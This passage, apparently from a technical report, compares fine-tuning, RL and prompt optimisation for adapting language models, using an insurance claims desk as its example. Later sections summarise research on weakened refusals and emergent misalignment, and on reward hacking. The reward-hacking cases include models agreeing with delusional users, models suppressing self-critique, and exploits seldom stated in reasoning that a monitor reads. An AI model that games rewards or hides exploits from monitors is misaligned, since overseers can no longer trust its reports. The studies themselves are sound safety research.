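A changed rule differs from a new conclusion because the adaptation data may contain no information about the changed rule. The energy task's shifted probabilities were a mild example. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used artificial languages to control exactly how large the change was. In one of the grammars, a valid string can contain the sequence 658731 but never 658831, because a 7 must directly follow every 8. The models received up to 1,024 valid strings, either in training or in context, with no instructions.

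The test measured whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. The score is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After enough fine-tuning, all 18 models scored above 0.99. In-context results varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the context, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, although a few, including Qwen-2.5-7B, scored nearly as well in context.

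Ghosh and colleagues then tested the adapted models on languages with one to five changed grammar rules. Fine-tuning lost its lead, and the two methods performed almost equally. Both did well only on the language closest to the original. These results are unsurprising because neither the training strings nor the context showed the new rules.

This study uses the same models and data for both methods, but not the same amount of compute. It covers models with up to 13 billion parameters that were not trained to follow instructions. When the same researchers used MNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs, fine-tuning did better than in-context adaptation out of distribution, so the tie may not hold for ordinary language.

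### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

An insurer can usually tell its model about a rule change by editing the policy terms in the file. A model trained on the old terms then has to follow the new ones instead.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with left and right. The prompt stated the new rule in both tests. The table shows scores under the new rules; the navigation score is the share of correct steps.

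| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score, though only slightly in the card game, while SFT lowered them all. RL also depended on some initial SFT to stabilise the model's output format. Both methods used the same model and tasks but different training text, because the SFT model imitated fixed answers while the RL model learned from its own attempts and a checker's feedback.

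*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the failure to the prompts used in training. The researchers reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, where the test prompt replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with new commands such as the numbers 1 to 4. Early in training, the models mostly used the new commands, but later they went back to the old words. When the researchers scored these answers under the old rule, the models did about as well as on ordinary test puzzles. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training.

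The remedy was to name the four directions with random words in each Sokoban training example and define those words in the prompt. This greatly improved results with unseen commands and had little effect on ordinary puzzles. The claims desk could treat its standard excess the same way. If every training file has an excess of 250 euros, the model can reach the right decision without reading the figure, and may keep using 250 after the insurer raises it to 500. Training files with different excesses, and decisions to match, would teach it to use the figure in each file.

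The quantity of training data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks from other areas, including science and planning. GRPO raised the average on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but GRPO had used eight attempts per problem. The gap closed as the researchers gave SFT more data:

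| Data for SFT | Number of examples | Other benchmarks, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | about 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct solutions as in the RL run | about 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many attempts as in the RL run, right or wrong | about 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | Better |

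Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions helped because many of their intermediate steps were correct.

Output format may explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the SFT model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scorer probably could not parse most of the SFT model's answers. This benchmark accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

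*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes SFT's poor generalisation to the loss function rather than the data. Standard SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, so the paper's method multiplies each token's loss by its probability. A file whose correct decision has a probability of 0.2 then produces an update only 1.8 times as large as one at 0.9, instead of eight times as large. The method outperformed standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. The two explanations are compatible, since reweighting the loss and varying the data could both make a model less dependent on one prompt.

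*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the studies behind the slogan differed in how long they trained and in whether the example answers contained long reasoning. The slogan is therefore unreliable as a general rule about SFT and RL, but it does describe SFT on short answers with one fixed prompt, which is how a desk would most naturally train on its settled files. SFT can also depend on RL indirectly, since the best dataset in Hou and colleagues' experiments came mostly from a model already trained with RL.

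### From easy cases to hard ones

Testing a model on harder cases than it was trained on helps show whether it has learned a procedure or only the answers to simple cases. Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a 6 × 6 grid and tested them on grids of up to 10 × 10 with two boxes. SFT on the correct moves alone did badly on the harder puzzles. SFT on examples with step-by-step reasoning, generated by an RL-trained model, did much better, and combining these examples with varied prompts matched or beat RL.

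Gains from RL on easy tasks transfer well to hard ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 agents in five environments: a simulated online shop (WebShop), household chores described in text (AlfWorld), crafting items from Minecraft (TextCraft), moving through a grid (BabyAI) and answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on hard tasks.

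| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| AlfWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

Training on easy tasks alone gave between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks gave. A desk with few complex claims could therefore still improve a model a lot by training it on simple ones. The evidence is mixed for training on easy tasks first and hard ones second. Xi and colleagues recommend this order and describe it as best in most cases, but it had the highest overall score in only five of their ten cases.

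### Other observations and other actions

Much less of the improvement carries over to a different environment. Xi and colleagues trained each agent in one environment and tested it in all five. The table shows how many points each agent scored above or below the untrained model.

| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, average of the others | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, average of the others |
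|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |

Some large effects don't show in the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Both environments involve searching, and the agent had learned to enter the key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Training on BabyAI lowered the same score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions at every step, which WebShop does not provide. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

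Training in more environments is an obvious remedy. Agents trained in all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, did well in all of them, but this did not test them in new environments. In a stricter test, the 7B model was trained in two environments and tested in the other three, with uneven results. Training on WebShop and then any of three other environments raised TextCraft scores by 10 to 16 points, but adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. The order also mattered, as training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order did.

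*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. The Meta-led team trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The table shows their results for a model that had some SFT first. The last column is the unweighted average of the changes in the other three environments.

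| Trained in | Average text per state | Average attempt | Gain in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld, a simulated laboratory | 2,851 characters | 43.5 steps | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 characters | 44.0 steps | +35.7 points | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 characters | 33.9 steps | +28.7 points | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 characters | 42.0 steps | +60.6 points | −6.7 points |

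The different starting models may explain the conflict with Xi and colleagues' results. Llama initially had almost no success in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues gave it some training there before the experiment. Their later RL could erase skills the model had only just acquired. Part of the measured loss may therefore be forgetting rather than a failure to transfer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents lose less performance in other environments when the training environment requires a lot of reading and long plans, and that realism matters less. ALFWorld's chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks, but training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13%. With only four environments, many other properties could explain the ranking, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The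 advantage also shrank when training ran for twice as many steps, after which the Sokoban model lost an average of 4.7 points in the other environments, the same as the WebShop model.

In a more direct test, the researchers lengthened the observations in about half the training attempts by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. This improved the combined score in other environments by between 6% and 43%, compared with training without the details. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below those of the starting model, so the details only reduced the damage from training.

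Step-by-step reasoning also helped preserve performance. The ALFWorld-trained model scored 30.5% on WebShop when it reasoned before each action, and 1.0% when it was trained and tested without reasoning. Omitting the reasoning sometimes improved results in the training environment, so a desk that tests only on familiar claims could easily make the mistake of leaving it out.

Both studies show that RL in one environment prepares a model poorly for another. Neither tested demonstrations or an optimised prompt in the new environments, so they do not show that in-context adaptation works better.

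### Prompts that fit the training tasks too closely

Optimising a prompt can cause overfitting even when the model's weights stay fixed. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to improve the prompt of a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three named tasks, such as the folder where a web server's test page had to go. These details helped on the tasks they came from but were of little use on others.

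The researchers then tested the agent on those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones. GEPA's prompt solved 54.5%, below the original prompt's 56.8%. With two runs per task, that is 24 successes against 25, a difference of one run. Subtracting the results on the original 12 tasks gives a better picture of the new ones:

| Agent | Successful runs on the 12 original tasks | Successful runs on the 10 new tasks |
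|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 |
| GEPA, which edits the prompt | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 |
| Meta Harness, which edits the agent's control code | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL, which can edit both | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 |

GEPA's drop from ten successes to seven could still be due to chance, but the task names in the prompt make overfitting a plausible cause. A second search on all 22 tasks produced a 195-line prompt that included lessons for five named tasks. With this prompt, the agent solved 72.7% of the 22 tasks, but nobody tested it on any others.

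Meta Harness made more general edits. On the original tasks, it mainly improved how the agent detects that a command has finished, which helps with almost any command-line task. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and the samples are small, so its lead over the other methods needs independent confirmation.

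An insurer can look for this kind of overfitting by reading the prompt. If an instruction names a particular garage or repeats details from one old claim, an adjuster can delete it or rewrite it as a general rule, then test the revised prompt on files the search did not use. Overfitting in the weights is much harder to find, because it may show up only when the model decides an unfamiliar claim.

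## Forgetting, safety behaviour and reward hacking

A model that decides familiar claims well may also have changed in ways that claims tests don't measure. Training can weaken existing skills or make the model more likely to help with harmful requests. If the training score has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. Prompt optimisation can cause some of the same problems, but there they are usually easier to find and undo.

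### How far training moves a model

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities after training on a new task. It matters little if a desk's model only answers "pay", "refuse" or "investigate", but it matters more if the model also writes to customers. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that the model must answer in lowercase letters. A model that has learned the mathematics but forgotten how to follow such instructions fails the whole request. In that study, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

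KL divergence from the base model measures how far training has moved a model's answers. For one input x it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where π₀ is the base model, π is the trained model and the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is then averaged over inputs from the new task. The distillation loss described earlier averages over the student's answers, whereas this version averages over the base model's.

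Suppose a claim needs an investigator, and the desk's software accepts either "investigate" or "refer" for that decision. The settled files always use "refer".

| Answer | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "investigate" | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.01 |
| "refer" | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.89 |
| "pay" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL from the base model | 0 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

Both trained models make the right decision 90% of the time. RL rewards both wordings, so in this idealised case it raises their probabilities in proportion. SFT also trains the model to switch to the wording in the files, which moves it further from the base model without improving its decisions.

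### Why RL often forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether such differences lead to forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and measured its performance on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO used a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty for drifting from the base model. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the earlier abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on the unrelated benchmarks.

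Across the language-model experiments, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a toy task in which a small network classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels that kept the network closest to its starting point, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor of forgetting.

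Two differences between RL and SFT could explain the result. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it makes bad answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry questions. Imitating only the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that used good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the training text mattered more than the penalties for failure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, and attributed the difference to RL's use of on-policy data.

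### The effect of the learning rate

More recent experiments suggest that a high learning rate causes much of the forgetting attributed to SFT. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. In one setting from *Retaining by Doing* where SFT had caused severe forgetting, a better-tuned SFT run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

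The main comparison is between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model, given the correct answer, scores each token of an attempt by the model being trained. The table shows the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and retention.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: earlier abilities lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: earlier abilities lost |
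|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 points | 1.4 points | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT did about as well as the on-policy method on chemistry and tool use, but clearly worse on the bar exam. Choosing the SFT settings by chemistry score alone would have raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered the score for earlier abilities by a further 7.1 points.

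Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, reached a similar conclusion about distillation. They varied the learning rate, the loss and the source of the training text separately. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, performance fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. The intruder dimensions found in LoRA models also became more common at high learning rates.

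These results do not fully overturn those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. Joshi and colleagues used a larger model but compared SFT with GRPO in only one setting. RL may still have an advantage, especially on tasks that require a large change in behaviour, but a desk that sees heavy forgetting after SFT should try a lower learning rate before paying for RL.

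RL doesn't prevent forgetting either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read text and images on a series of recent tasks and found that standard RL still caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that KL divergence on the new task is a good guide only when the old and new tasks are similar. If D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, they prove that

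change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. With a reward between 0 and 1 and 50-token decisions, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 7 percentage points. At 0.01 the limit is 50 points, which gives little reassurance. A desk that trains a motor model on property claims could measure D on its old motor files.

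Drift can also be a poor predictor of forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a model trained with SFT and one trained with on-policy distillation drifted almost equally far by a different measure, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that an RL-trained model had a larger KL divergence than an SFT model but forgot less. Their RL run started from the SFT model and they measured divergence on the old tasks, so this does not directly test the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

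Testing a model's earlier abilities directly is safer than relying on the training loss or the size of the weight changes, neither of which had revealed the forgetting. A few tests can be enough. Joshi and colleagues measured nine kinds of ability, but they arrived at the same settings using only tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests.

### Weaker refusals and broader misbehaviour

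Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour that further training can damage. Joshi and colleagues used training data unrelated to safety, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) were among the abilities that suffered most at high learning rates. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

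In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the misaligned content are outside the training domain. This benchmark covers eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

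Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but varies considerably between test questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also found that earlier reports that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment largely failed to hold up once they controlled for response length.

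If an insurer's training set includes unfair refusals of claims, the model might repeat them and also become less honest in its letters to customers. None of these experiments used insurance claims, so the size of that risk is unknown.

### Safety loss and recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning makes many decisions more accurate, but it can also make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often models gave substantial help with harmful requests. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model tested (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest (8 billion), though the increase in the largest could be due to chance. Safety tests should therefore use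 the same reasoning setting as the deployed system.

The team then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores their answers and moves the weights towards the better-scoring copies. A second term acts as an anchor:

θ ← θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here g is the direction suggested by the scores, α is the step size and λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back to their starting values. During training, the model's context also contained a safety instruction, which the researchers removed for the test.

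| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5% | Not reported |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| After ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| After the same method without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| After GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG brought the unsafe rate back to about that of the original model with almost no loss in mathematics performance. It used only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, but generated 90,000 responses. The GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and 19,200 responses, so the table does not show which algorithm is better. The researchers trained only once with each method, used the same model as judge in training and testing, and had already used the test prompts to check earlier exploratory runs. The recovery is promising but needs to be confirmed with new prompts and an independent judge. The researchers also did not test whether the model refuses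 harmless requests too often after ESPG.

### Skewed examples in the context

A model with fixed weights can also learn unwanted behaviour from its context, such as the frequency bias in the bandit experiments. If nine of the ten past claims in a prompt were paid, a claims model may be more likely to pay the next one. Examples of unfair refusals could likewise make it refuse claims more often.

Such a shift lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, because the examples don't change the model itself. But if the desk saves decisions made under a bad prompt and later retrieves them as examples, that prompt can keep influencing the model after the desk deletes it. The desk should therefore record which prompt produced each decision.

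### The same flawed reward under both routes

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared how it develops under prompt optimisation and RL. They gave GEPA and RL the same deliberately flawed rewards, with Qwen3-30B-A3B doing the tasks in both cases:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
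- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreement if the user's history showed a trusting attitude to AI, and a sensible reply if the user was sceptical.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its own answer. The grader read that list, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

A monitoring model then looked at cases of reward hacking and judged whether the exploit was stated in words. For GEPA it read the optimised prompt, and for RL it read the model's reasoning. In the word puzzle, RL-trained models that frequently used the exploit almost never mentioned it:

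| Method | Text the monitor read | Share of exploits stated |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, told to look for exploits | Prompt | 93% |
| GEPA, standard instructions | Prompt | 32% |
| RL | Model's reasoning | 1% |

One optimised prompt included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." Anyone who knows the task can see the problem with this instruction. The 32% figure comes from a single search because GEPA with standard instructions seldom found the exploit.

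The gap was smaller in the conversations. Among the RL-trained models that exploited the reward most often, the exploit appeared explicitly in the reasoning 45% of the time. A check with a second judge suggested the true figure might be about 75%, because it is often unclear whether the reasoning gives the real motive. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. More complex exploits, such as cheating on a programming test, often show up in an RL-trained model's reasoning too.

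RL scored higher on the flawed reward than any prompt did in two of the three tasks, although it needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. Prompt search may therefore miss an exploit that RL would find. It can still serve as a low-compute check on a reward before RL begins, particularly if the search is told to look for exploits.

### Removing an exploit from a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll had another model edit the optimised prompts to remove the exploits. The results for the word puzzle depended on how much information the editing model had. The "true reward" measures how well the model did the intended task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

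| Prompt | True reward | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Edited with only a general definition of reward hacking | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two tasks. But in the word puzzle, the editing model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. A claims adjuster reviewing a prompt would know what the task requires.

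### What an insurer can inspect and undo

If the desk rewards every refusal that the customer does not challenge, the easiest way to score well is to refuse customers who are unlikely to complain. A prompt search might produce the instruction "Refuse late reports from customers who do not mention the policy terms." An adjuster could spot and delete that line, then use the desk's records to find which earlier claims to review.

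RL could teach the model the same habit without producing any such line. The usual accuracy figures would not reveal it, because they count the unchallenged refusals as correct. Someone at the desk would have to suspect the problem first, then test pairs of files that differ only in how the customer writes. Rare habits also take a lot of testing. If a habit affects one file in 1,000, the desk needs about 3,000 random files for a 95% chance of including at least one affected file.

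Undoing an entire weight change is simple if the desk has kept the old weights or a separate LoRA adapter. Removing one habit while keeping everything else the model learned is much harder. It usually takes more training, as in the VibeThinker experiment, followed by another round of tests for side effects.

For high-stakes decisions, this is a strong reason to keep rules in the context where possible. But reading a prompt only partly shows what the model will do, because the model may not follow it as a reader expects. Of the 56 optimised prompts that led to little or no reward hacking in the multiple-choice test, 30 contained an instruction to use the exploit. Most of these 30 involved one type of hint, and the model did not follow the instruction reliably.

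Behaviour can also come from the weights without appearing in the prompt. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the search did not need to add an instruction against self-criticism. Biddulph and Carroll also found a few prompts that encouraged reward hacking indirectly, and they note that other search methods can produce effective prompts that no one can read. The desk therefore has to test its prompts on real files as well as read them, and should repeat the tests after deleting an instruction to check that the behaviour has stopped.

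## Which models can be trained, and moving an adaptation to a new one

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and decides whether a customer, such as an insurer, may train the model and how long it can use the result. Anyone with the hardware can train an open-weight model and back up its weights. The access an organisation has to a model therefore often determines whether it uses post-training or in-context adaptation, before it has compared their accuracy or cost.

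### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out the self-serve service that let customers upload examples and train some of its models. The October date below comes from *Deprecations*, an earlier version of OpenAI's list of retirements, and the other dates come from the current list.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
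| 2 July 2026 | Only organisations that have used a tuned model in the past 60 days can start new training runs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled removal of tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | No customer can start a new training run |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI keeps each tuned model running until it retires the base model, so a GPT-4.1 model tuned on the last possible day, 5 January, would run for only nine days unless the customer could arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI announced the January shutdown three months ahead, although it normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models.

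The notice gives no reason for ending the service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. Another wrote that customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. These models date from April 2025, so customers who wanted OpenAI's newest models already had to rely on context.

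Other closed providers still offer some training. In the Foundry blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft said existing customers could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until 31 March 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would run for a year after training ended. Microsoft set these dates before OpenAI's May announcement, so they may have changed. Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers saved versions (checkpoints) of its Nova models and the infrastructure to train them. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), Reddit uses it for content moderation and reports fewer missed threats.

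### How far open-weight models trail

Companies that want to keep control of a trained model can start from open weights. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trained its own model from Kimi K2.5, and Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of text about cybersecurity. Suppliers now sell much of what this training requires, such as data preparation and GPU rental.

This is still a minority practice. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an economist at the expense platform Ramp who calls the growth in business spending on open-weight models "marginal but meaningful". A researcher at the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that interest is strongest in heavily regulated industries, where companies want to keep data on their own machines, and in businesses with enough traffic to care about unit costs. A large insurer could fit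 both descriptions.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights became public.

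A general index is only a rough guide to claims work. In *InsClaimBench*, the rank of the open-weight Kimi-K2.6 varied widely between lines of insurance. The leading open models are also too large for most insurers to train. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each before training began.

A smaller model may not be much worse than a larger one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues), a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters, compares many models on law, tax, journalism, safety and general skills. Qwen3.6-35B averaged 71.7%, while Qwen3.5-397B, a model of the previous generation with 11 times as many parameters, averaged 73.0%. The best closed model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79.5%.

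### Why an adapter does not fit a new model

When a better base model comes out, the desk cannot simply attach its old LoRA adapter. The adapter adds a correction BA to a particular weight matrix W. Training fits A and B to that matrix's inputs and outputs, which have different meanings in another model.

Suppose a new model differs from the old one only in the order of the 4,096 numbers passed between its layers, with all its matrices rearranged to match. It gives exactly the same answers, but the old adapter fails because A now multiplies each number by a weight meant for a different one. In this artificial case, a developer could fix the adapter by reordering its rows and columns. Separately trained models differ in much more than order, and often in width and number of layers, so an adapter usually cannot be converted exactly. It may still work on a slightly updated version of the same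 model, but the desk would have to test it.

The tuned behaviour can be transferred to a new model even if the matrices cannot. The old tuned model can decide a set of files, and the new model can be trained on those decisions. This needs no new labels, but the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. If the old model is closed, the desk has to collect its decisions before it is shut down. For open models, SIA-Lab's method, described earlier, could help because it trains one model on the changes that RL made to another. Comparing token probabilities is simplest if the two models share a vocabulary.

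### What the desk can keep

The labelled files, the reward and the tests do not depend on the model, so they can be reused with a new one. Since labels usually cost much more than compute, retraining can cost far less than the first adaptation. Companies that train their own models already retrain on new base models. C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, has repeated its training process on five generations of open models, according to Lorica. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that Thomson Reuters has changed its base model "many times".

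Replacing a large model still takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues took three months to go from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to finished models. They expect later rounds to go faster because they can reuse the training pipeline.

The desk should keep its tests and prompts in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform and stored prompt objects to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move their tests and prompts elsewhere.

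### Moving prompts

A desk that adapts a closed model only through prompts also has to move to a new model when the provider retires the old one. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. It changed its recommended replacement from GPT-5.6-Sol to GPT-6.1-Sol during the notice period.

A prompt found using one model can be used with any other, but it may help the new model less. Two experiments compared prompts found using the model being tested with prompts transferred from another model. One tested GEPA prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the other, by Dumitrescu and colleagues, tested prompts from their simpler search method, ReAPO, on Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the gain over the unadapted model in percentage points.

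| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini, own GEPA prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, prompt from Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B, own ReAPO prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, prompt from GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +31.0 | +27.7 | +6.9 | +8.7 |
| HoVer | +5.3 | +8.3 | +20.2 | +16.6 |
| AIME-2025 | +10.0 | +3.3 | +9.0 | +2.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | +5.9 | +1.1 | +8.4 | +8.2 |
| PUPA | +15.9 | +11.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| IFBench | +4.9 | +2.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
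| Average | +12.2 | +9.0 | +11.1 | +8.9 |

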